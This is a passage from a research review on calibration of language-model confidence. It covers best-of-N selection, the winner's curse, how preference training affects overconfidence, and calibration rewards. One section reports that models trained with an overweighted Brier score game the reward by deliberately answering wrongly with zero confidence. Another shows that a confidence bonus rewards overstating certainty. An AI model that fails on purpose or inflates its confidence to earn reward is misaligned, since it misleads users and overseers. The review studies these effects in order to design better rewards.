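The proposition requires that, above the threshold, a more confident answer never scores lower than a less confident one. Then, for any N, the average gap among answers above the threshold is at least as large for the selected answers as for the base model's. If confidence varies above the threshold, the selected answers' average gap is strictly larger whenever N is at least 2.

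The proof uses the weight N × U^(N−1) that best-of-N gives each answer, as in the formula for hedging. This weight rises with the selector's score. Above the threshold, the gap rises with confidence, so a selector that favours confidence gives more weight to answers with larger gaps.

For example, suppose p is 0.5, the threshold is 0.7, and the model's answers have confidence 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The gaps are 0.04 and 0.16, for an average of 0.10. Picking the more confident of two answers raises the average to 0.13, because three-quarters of pairs include an answer with confidence 0.9. As N grows, the average approaches 0.16.

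The proposition's condition implies that a confident wrong answer never scores below a less confident correct one, and many ordinary selectors would not meet it. Datta and Baitalik's judge, for example, chose correct hedged answers over wrong unhedged ones. The condition is more realistic when the candidates are equally correct or the judge can't check them.

The selector in the main experiment also broke the condition, in 64.4% of the cases where several answers were above the threshold. Lovén and colleagues therefore repeated the Qwen experiment with a selector that always met the condition, and the bonus still worsened calibration.

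Rare answers with modest confidence and very high scores can shrink the gap as N grows, as in the earlier example with a few high-scoring hedged answers. The proof therefore requires more than a general tendency to favour confidence.

The proposition also compares confidence with the chance that a single sample is right, but a selector that recognises right answers will pick one that is more likely to be right than a single sample. If each sample had a 50% chance of being right and the selected answer was almost always right, 90% confidence would count as overconfident under the proposition even though it would be too low.

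### Selecting by the model's own confidence

Some methods meet the condition because they use the model's own confidence as the score. Developers like these methods because they take little compute and need no separate reward model.

*SCATR* (Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) compared several confidence scores based on token probabilities and found that they often did little better than choosing at random. The researchers suspect that models are often overconfident in wrong answers and underconfident in right ones. They trained a small scorer on the model's internal activations, using a few hundred problems with known answers. This scorer improved accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over the best confidence score.

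Selecting answers poorly by confidence can hurt calibration as well as accuracy. If selection raises confidence but accuracy stays the same, the selected answers are more overconfident on average than the originals, unless the model was underconfident to begin with.

Selecting for confidence is riskiest on hard problems. In *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated gpt-oss-120b's token probabilities were as it wrote solutions to programming problems. A higher score meant more confidence. Across the whole benchmark, correct solutions scored higher on average than wrong ones. But on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong solutions averaged 9.03 and correct ones 8.79.

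Many wrong solutions to hard problems, where users most need a warning, also had extremely high confidence. Best-of-N selects for such extremes, so it can pick a confident error even when the averages differ little.

Training a model to state its confidence accurately can make this kind of selection more useful. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for both correctness and calibration. They then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest stated confidence. Average accuracy across seven question sets rose as they sampled more answers.

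Accuracy rose further when each sample voted for its answer and the votes of more confident samples counted for more. Damani and colleagues did not report the calibration of the answers selected by either method, so it is unclear whether accuracy rose as much as confidence.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained a small model to state calibrated confidence. On 100 very hard maths problems, its confidence was more useful for selecting answers than either a simple majority vote or the stated confidence of a model trained only for correctness.

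But even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence will help pick the right answer. Wu and colleagues describe a model that gives two answers to one question, one right and one wrong, each with confidence 1/2. It gives three answers to another, one right and two wrong, each with confidence 1/3. The model is perfectly calibrated, since half of its answers at confidence 1/2 are right and a third of those at confidence 1/3 are right. Yet all its answers to a given question have the same confidence, so confidence provides no reason to prefer the right one.

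A model's calibration can come entirely from telling easy questions from hard ones, but best-of-N selection requires telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. If every answer to a question had the same stated confidence, a selector relying on confidence would have to choose at random, which would leave accuracy and calibration unchanged. If the stated confidences also contained small random errors, the selector would pick the answer with the largest upward error.

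### The winner's curse

The highest of several imperfect scores is likely to be too high, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states 50%, 60% or 70% confidence at random, so that its average confidence matches its accuracy. If we sample eight answers and keep the most confident one, in 96% of cases at least one of the eight will state 70%, and the average confidence of the answers we keep rises to 69.6%. Their accuracy stays at 60% because the differences in confidence were random, so selection has created almost 10 points of overconfidence.

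The effect is smaller if confidence varies less. When Damani and colleagues had their trained model reassess the same answer several times, its stated confidence usually changed little. Averaging the assessments, which lets random errors cancel out, modestly improved the Brier score. Taking the maximum would instead favour upward errors.

The curse also affects methods that use the most common answer's share of the samples as its confidence. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) proves that this share is too high on average. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one in a batch of five samples must appear at least three times, so its share averages 69% even though its true share is 50%. The paper instead proposes choosing the answer with one batch and measuring its share with another. Since the second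 batch isn't used to choose the answer, the curse does not inflate the measured share.

Fresh samples correct the estimate of how often the model gives an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, examined majority voting on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. On more than a quarter of the problems, wrong answers outvoted right ones for both models they tested. In such cases, adding votes makes the chosen answer less likely to be right. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among nine samples is right only 27% of the time.

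Developers face the same curse when they choose between whole systems. Li and Long compared 25 ways of using gpt-4.1-mini to solve school maths problems, varying details of how the system produced its answers. They chose the best performer on one set of problems and calculated a standard 95% upper limit on its error rate. That limit should have been too low about 5% of the time, but when they checked it on other problems, it was too low in 22.5% of trials. A company that chooses its best-performing setup and reports its accuracy using the same data will therefore tend to overstate that accuracy.

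With reward models, the curse applies to the score of the selected answer. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when N is large, the result depends on a tiny part of the score range. With 64 samples, the chance that at least one falls in the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%, so about half of the selected answers come from that top 1%. A reward model could be accurate on average and still do badly there.

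This could hide a bias against hedging too. A reward model might penalise hedged answers only slightly on average but give them almost none of its highest scores. A developer would have to check the highest-scoring answers to detect this.

Selection can still work when the score is inflated. In the theoretical analysis by Gui and colleagues, the selected answers keep improving as the number of candidates grows if the score's errors follow a bell curve and don't depend on the quality of the answer. If extreme errors are common enough, the selected answers eventually become no better than ones picked at random.

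The researchers then tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on real answers, with 32 candidates per question. Failures at the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in programming. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that quality eventually fell as the number of candidates grew, in a test with a small reward model trained on preferences between summaries. The paper proposes "hedging" as a remedy, by which it means a less aggressive selection rule, not cautious wording.

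Both papers measured the quality of the selected answers, so they don't show how selection affects expressions of uncertainty. Users of an ordinary chatbot never see the reward model's score, so an inflated score can't mislead them directly. It becomes a problem if developers display the score as a confidence estimate or use it to decide which answers need a warning.

### Pruning unsure answers and reasoning

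The effect of pruning by confidence depends on what it discards. Withholding low-confidence answers altogether can make the remaining answers more reliable. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) found that stricter confidence thresholds generally raised the accuracy of the answers a model still gave to competition maths problems.

It is riskier to discard unsure reasoning and replace it with a more confident attempt. Kong and colleagues suggest low confidence early in a solution can be a good sign on a hard problem, because it may mean the model is exploring several approaches. High confidence from the start may mean it has committed to one too soon.

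They tested this idea by scoring each solution as its confidence near the end of the reasoning minus a multiple of its confidence near the beginning. Selecting by this score solved 69.7% of the programming problems, compared with 65.7% for a single sample. The score still rewards confidence at the end, so the gain in accuracy is not evidence that the selected solutions were better calibrated.

The finding suggests that a system that stops unsure attempts early could discard some of its best reasoning on hard problems. The same rule could work well on easy problems. Kong and colleagues discuss another study in which choosing solutions with high early confidence improved mathematical reasoning, and they attribute the different results to problem difficulty. When a model already solves most problems of a given kind, its early confidence is usually justified.

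This evidence is indirect, because the researchers selected among finished solutions rather than stopping any early. They also measured token probabilities, which can be high even when a model writes "wait, this may be wrong." To test whether pruning removes useful doubt, researchers would have to label the reasoning steps that express doubt in words, remove them from some attempts but not others, and compare the accuracy and confidence of the final answers. They could test the effect of training data in a similar way, by training one copy of a model on all the examples and another on a set without the honestly hedged ones, then testing both on questions they often get wrong.

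## Does training on judged quality make the model itself more overconfident?

Training on judged quality can make a model more overconfident, but the effect depends on the reward and on whether the model states its confidence during training. In the best experiment on this, training with an ordinary reward model pushed a small chatbot towards claiming certainty on every question, while training with a corrected reward model did not. But the chatbot was already very overconfident before this training, and some recent models understate their confidence.

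### Before and after preference training

Early evidence of the problem came from GPT-4's token probabilities. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but OpenAI found that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improved. The finding did not show whether the wording of answers had also changed.

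In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave models multiple-choice exam questions, usually with an instruction to express certainty or doubt, and counted the hedges and markers of certainty in the answers. Among three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family, the pretrained model and the one fine-tuned on example answers used more hedges than markers of certainty, while the one trained with RLHF used more markers of certainty. Meta's Llama 2 models showed a similar reversal between the pretrained and chat versions, although the smallest chat model still hedged more often than it expressed certainty.

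Across the nine chatbots tested, 20% of answers contained a marker of certainty and 14% contained a hedge. Answers with a marker of certainty were correct more often than hedged ones (53% versus 32%), but nearly half were still wrong.

These comparisons can't show that RLHF caused the change. The OpenAI models may have differed in other ways, and the Llama 2 chat models had gone through both fine-tuning on examples and RLHF.

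Leng and colleagues made a similar comparison by asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 when answering commonsense questions. They tested a Llama 3 model before and after PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF, and a Tulu 2 model before and after DPO. The ratings were spread out before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards. But higher confidence can be justified if accuracy also rises, and because the models were public releases, the comparison could not control for what else changed between versions.

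### Changing only the reward

Leng and colleagues therefore ran their own training on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Both had already learned from example answers but had not gone through RLHF. Each model went through four versions of PPO, using the same 20,480 prompts:

- **Ordinary PPO** used the prompts as they were, with an ordinary reward model.
- **The control** added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, but kept the ordinary reward model.
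- **PPO-M** used the control's prompts with a retrained reward model.
- **PPO-C** also asked for confidence scores, but kept the ordinary reward model and adjusted its scores.

For PPO-M, they corrected the reward model in the same way as in their earlier test. They attached a high and a low confidence score to each answer in a preference pair and minimised this loss, where R is the reward model's score:

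loss = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The first term is small when the reward model gives the chosen answer a higher score if it is paired with high confidence rather than low. The second is small when the rejected answer scores higher with low confidence. Either term is 0.13 if the intended version scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training pushes the scores towards the intended order.

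This method is easy to apply because it needs no answer key. But without one, it treats the answer raters chose as the one that deserves confidence, even if that answer is false and they chose it because it sounded better.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, so that the reward model can't respond to it, and then calculates the reward as

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

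- r̂ is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence score.
- r̄ is a running average of such scores. After each batch, the new average is 0.1 times the batch's mean plus 0.9 times the old average.
- s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- w sets the size of the adjustment and equals 2.

Suppose the running average is 0. An answer that scores 1 gets a reward of 1.8 with 90% confidence and 0.6 with 30%. An answer that scores −1 gets −1.8 with 90% confidence and −0.6 with 30%. High confidence raises the reward for answers that score above the average and lowers it for those that score below it.

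However, the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best strategy is to state 100% whenever the expected score is above average and 0% whenever it is below. PPO-C is therefore not a proper scoring rule. It also compares scores across different questions, which can cause the same errors as a fixed cutoff.

### What the repairs changed

The table averages the published results over six question sets on maths, science, common sense, misconceptions, counting and professional knowledge. The models answered without first writing out their reasoning.

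| Training | Llama: ECE | Llama: accuracy | Mistral: ECE | Mistral: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.43 | 51.5% | 0.40 | 55.2% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 54.1% | 0.40 | 55.7% |
| Control | 0.46 | 53.8% | 0.41 | 55.4% |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 54.4% | 0.33 | 55.7% |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 53.6% | 0.35 | 55.1% |

Comparing the control with PPO-M gives the clearest causal test, because only the reward model differs. PPO-M had a lower calibration error than the control on all six question sets for both models, with similar average accuracy. So the reward model's bias toward high confidence, which Leng and colleagues found in their earlier test, carries over to the model it is used to train.

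Ordinary PPO had much less effect. Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration, and for Mistral the calibration error rose slightly on five of the six question sets. But for Llama the error fell in nine of twelve comparisons, including those in which the model reasoned first. The effect was probably smaller because the model was not asked for a confidence score during ordinary PPO, so the reward model could not reward a high one. Lamparth and colleagues also saw little change in stated confidence after ordinary training with a biased reward model.

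A model's calibration error (ECE) can fall even as its confidence rises. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, Llama's average confidence was 94% at the start, 95% after ordinary PPO, almost 100% in the control, 92% after PPO-M and 87% after PPO-C. Ordinary PPO seems to have improved Llama's calibration by raising its accuracy more than its confidence.

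The repairs did less to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the starting Llama model's confidence scored 0.55 on average, the control 0.51 and PPO-M 0.56. For Mistral, PPO-M reduced the score from 0.55 to 0.52. On science questions, the Mistral model's confidence closely matched its accuracy overall (an ECE of 0.01), but was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.51).

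Neither repair lowered general quality much. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, Llama got 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M loss to DPO and applied it to a Mistral model that had already gone through ordinary DPO. Average calibration error fell from 0.40 to 0.26, and the separation score rose from 0.55 to 0.61. But another run on the same pairs of answers, without the confidence terms, reduced the error to 0.32, so about half of the improvement came from the extra training data. The confidence terms seem to account for the better separation, since the run without them scored 0.54.

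### Other causes of overconfidence

Preference training can't be the main source of the overconfidence in these small models. Before any preference training, the starting Llama model got 12% of the maths problems right when it answered directly, yet its average stated confidence was about 98%, so there was almost no room for its confidence to rise.

One possible cause is the example answers used for fine-tuning. People who write them usually know the answer or look it up, so they have no reason to hedge. A model trained on their answers may come to sound sure about facts it hasn't learned. Developers also use other chatbots to write examples, as the LLM-jp-4 team did, and those chatbots could pass on a confident style from their own preference training.

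Zhou and colleagues' results count somewhat against this explanation, because the OpenAI model fine-tuned on examples still used more hedges than markers of certainty. But that is only one model, and the prompts asked for such markers. A better test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same questions, one with only confident answers and the other with answers hedged wherever the model was likely to be wrong.

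Fine-tuning on examples can also improve calibration if the examples suit the purpose. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, in three ways on the same data, which included tasks where the model evaluated answers. Fine-tuning on examples gave an ECE of 0.034 and a separation score of 0.88. Reinforcement learning gave a separation score of 0.81, and DPO behaved similarly. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose.

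Another explanation is that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on whichever answers score best. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and those are also the chances that each is right. If training multiplies the odds of A by about 7.4, the model will give A 92% of the time, but A will still be right only 60% of the time. Token probabilities and repeated sampling would then both show overconfidence, even if neither answer contained a hedge and the reward didn't depend on tone.

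Sharpening fits the GPT-4 result well but explains less about stated confidence and wording. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token probabilities for the same questions. The worst failures occurred when the token probabilities were spread out but stated confidence was still high. When Zhou and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to its maximum, which flattens the probabilities, the models still used markers of certainty more often than hedges.

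A model's activations may contain a good estimate of how likely it is to be right even when it expresses too much confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in models' activations that tracked accuracy well and another that controlled stated confidence. The two were almost perpendicular, so a change along one gave almost no information about the other. The paper's method reduced calibration error by reading the accuracy signal and adjusting stated confidence to match.

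*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. In that case, the chat format itself adds to overconfidence.

Finally, a reward for correctness alone can encourage guessing even without a judge of quality, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. But *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared Qwen models and found that the effect on confidence depended on the kind of training. After fine-tuning on examples, correct reasoning had higher token-level confidence than incorrect reasoning almost throughout. After reinforcement learning, the two were almost indistinguishable at the start, but confidence over the full reasoning was useful for filtering answers. After distillation in which the model learned from another model's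 feedback on its outputs, incorrect reasoning could have higher confidence than correct reasoning.

### Are recent models still overconfident?

Many recent models are still overconfident, but whether a model is overconfident or underconfident now depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard tests such as logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

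Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Changing the range varied the difficulty without changing the type of question. The actual probabilities came from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual chance was 9.6%. When the range was wide enough to make the task easy, the models tended to be underconfident.

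People show the same pattern, and it doesn't require a general bias towards confidence. If stated confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident can therefore depend on how hard the benchmark's questions are.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on the lifespan questions, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, averaged 80% confidence when its guesses had a 53% chance of being right. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer reasoning model, averaged 50% confidence when the chance was 54%. The models also differ in size, age and training, so reasoning may not be the cause.

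*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models and found an even wider spread. The models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given date, were impossible to answer without specific records. Guessing among the four options with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

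Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. On the seemingly unanswerable questions, the strongest models often stated 25% confidence but guessed right much more often. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about exact words in well-known books. It was one of the newest models tested, so newer models are not reliably better calibrated.

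Small models still tend to give high confidence ratings whatever the question. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give ratings close to the maximum more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Leng and colleagues tested models in this size range, so their results may not predict how the same training would affect a much larger model.

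These tests also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, which users rarely do. A model that gives cautious percentages when asked could still answer without hedging by default. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged only about a quarter of their wrong answers, which suggests that underconfident numbers do not guarantee enough hedging in ordinary conversation.

For models released in autumn 2026, developers have published more about errors and abstention than about calibration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which models answered factual questions without web access. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

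If the two models know about the same amount, the additional answers must have been right about half the time. Giving those answers instead of abstaining is reasonable if the model hedges them, but not if it states them plainly. The card doesn't show how the model worded them, so the drop in abstention could mean more useful guesses or more guesses presented as fact.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a deliberately difficult set of conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Neither result measures confidence, but fewer errors make unhedged answers more honest even if the model hedges no more than before. At an error rate of 4.2%, most unhedged answers deserve readers' trust,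 but readers still need some way to tell which answers are wrong.

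## Can a training reward make honest uncertainty pay?

Training can reward honest uncertainty when a program can check the answers to the training questions. The best-tested method rewards a model for being right and penalizes it for the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. In one experiment, this method cut calibration error from 0.53 to 0.03, with accuracy almost as high as after training for correctness alone. But the benefit shrinks on unfamiliar tasks, and if sounding confident earns any extra reward, the model scores highest by overstating its chance of being right.

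### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, makes this argument central to its explanation of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state as fact. Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has to have seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20%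 of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but developers compare models by accuracy, which favours the ones that guess.

In one review of ten popular benchmarks, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10. Its rubric suggests that admitting ignorance could score lower than a "fair" answer that contains invented facts.

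*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

The argument strictly applies to abstaining, not hedging. "I'm not sure, but I think Ken Noda was 20" contains the right answer and should earn the full point, so right-or-wrong grading neither rewards nor penalizes hedging. An imperfect grader can penalize it, as GPT-4o would have done in Lee and colleagues' test, where it accepted many correct answers but rejected them once someone added a hedge.

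### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" still scores zero. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the grader sets

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

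Some school exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The net score below is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with the 1-point penalty stated in the question.

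| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score | Net score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer judging by accuracy alone would reject the safeguard for every model, while one judging by net score would adopt it for every model. The safeguard also improved the net score when the question didn't mention the penalty, so most of the reversal comes from penalising errors in the score, rather than from telling the model about the penalty. Even without the safeguard, stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

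The models still guessed too often when the penalty for errors was high. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

This kind of penalty has two limits as a way to encourage hedging. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. The penalty also influences only whether the model answers, so a 75% threshold doesn't reward the model for distinguishing answers it is 76% sure of from those it is 99% sure of.

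### From a threshold to a stated probability

Wu and colleagues tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, directly on the penalty. They gave each maths problem a random threshold, stated it in the prompt and scored the answer accordingly. But the threshold hardly affected how often the model abstained, and the model abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty.

They then had the model state its confidence, q, and averaged the score over every possible threshold, t. They rescaled the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which keeps the cutoff at t. The training program treats the model as answering whenever q is at least t. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average score is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

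Damani and colleagues had arrived at the same reward by adding a Brier score to the usual point for correctness:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has probability p of being right, three lines show that honesty is the best strategy:

1. Expected reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q².
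2. This equals p² − (q − p)².
3. The second term is zero only when q = p, so the best report is p, and the expected reward is then p².

The reward still favors accuracy, because the expected reward for an honest report, p², rises with the chance p that the answer is right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if the model reports 60%, while one with a 30% chance receives 0.09 if the model reports 30%. Claiming 100% for the first answer would cut its expected reward to 0.20.

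RLCR still favors guessing over saying "I don't know", which counts as wrong and earns zero at best. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states its confidence as 10%. The reward therefore encourages the model to guess and say how unsure it is, which is closer to hedging than to abstaining.

### How well it works

Damani and colleagues started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B model and trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two needed paragraphs and another third lacked both, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six question sets it had not trained on. A separation score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

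| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Separation | New tasks: accuracy | ECE | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training for correctness alone seems to improve calibration on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose. The model's accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) add up to 100%, as they would if its stated confidence were always 100%. On the new tasks, where accuracy barely changed, its calibration got worse.

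RLCR halved the starting model's calibration error on the new tasks, but the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy, 21 points on average, is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to the same question that couldn't all be true. A second training run, on maths, followed the same pattern. Expected calibration error (ECE) on maths was 0.39 for the starting model, 0.26 after correctness-only training and 0.10 after RLCR, but the RLCR model's ECE on other subjects was 0.25.

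The RLCR model writes a short analysis of its doubts before it states a number, but that analysis was not the main cause of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Wu and colleagues' version of the reward also worked well in maths, the subject it was trained on. On their 100 very hard problems, calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after correctness-only training, and accuracy was slightly higher. The separation score was 0.90, well above GPT-5's 0.71.

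They then tested the model, which had trained only on maths, on SimpleQA questions. Its calibration error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. That seems too generous. The model had become better at ranking its guesses (the separation score rose from 0.56 to 0.70), but it got only 6% of the questions right, so an error of 0.46 means that it still claimed roughly 50% confidence on average.

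### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

If the reward gives too much weight to the Brier score relative to correctness, a model can score higher by failing on purpose. With the Brier score alone, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 when p is 60%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the developer keeps the point for correctness but doubles the weight of the Brier score, an honest attempt earns 2p² − p on average. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so on hard questions the model still does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

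Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do exploit this loophole. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards on their own version of HotpotQA, also with some paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
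| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the double weight, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Models trained with such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 by the end. The effect is hard to predict, though, since the same weight barely changed accuracy on one set of maths problems and reduced it to almost zero on another.

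Tan and colleagues also worked out, in theory, which rewards encourage both accuracy and honest confidence. Apart from added constants, every such reward is a weighted average of Kalai and colleagues' penalty game over different thresholds. A developer can choose the weights, which determine whether the reward penalizes overconfidence more than excessive caution.

One of their rewards, for instance, gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The model still does best on average by reporting p. But if p is 60%, saying 80% lowers its average reward by 0.077 compared with saying 60%, while saying 40% lowers it by only 0.038. Under RLCR, either mistake lowers it by 0.04. The difference matters because a model can't know its exact chance of being right, so it will make some errors. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, only the overconfident errors did lasting damage, which is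 a reason to prefer a reward that punishes overconfidence more heavily.

During training, the models' confidence shifted in the direction the theory predicts, except in one run with many badly formatted answers. But the cautious reward in the example cut accuracy on the easier problems in one maths set from 53% to 33%, even though it gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly. The proof describes the best strategy, which training may not find. Tan and colleagues used three small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

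### What a bonus for confidence does

Developers want answers that are both correct and well liked, so they would probably combine a calibration reward with a score for quality. If the quality score favours confidence, a model can get more reward by overstating its confidence. A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest reports of confidence get the highest expected score, but Lovén and colleagues prove that adding any bonus that varies with stated confidence breaks this guarantee.

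The simplest case is a bonus that rises in a straight line. Suppose the Brier score has a weight of 1 and the model also earns 0.2 times its stated confidence r. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on r, its expected score is

−(r − p)² + 0.2r

The slope of this expression is −2(r − p) + 0.2, which is zero when r = p + 0.1. A model that is 60% likely to be right does best by reporting 70%. In general, the best r exceeds p by the bonus divided by twice the weight of the Brier score.

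A reader who knew about the bonus could correct any report below 100% by subtracting 10 points. But every answer with a true chance of 90% or more gets a report of 100%, so the reader can't tell those answers apart. And if the bonus comes from a reward model scoring some wordings higher than others, nobody is likely to know its size, which may vary from one question to the next.

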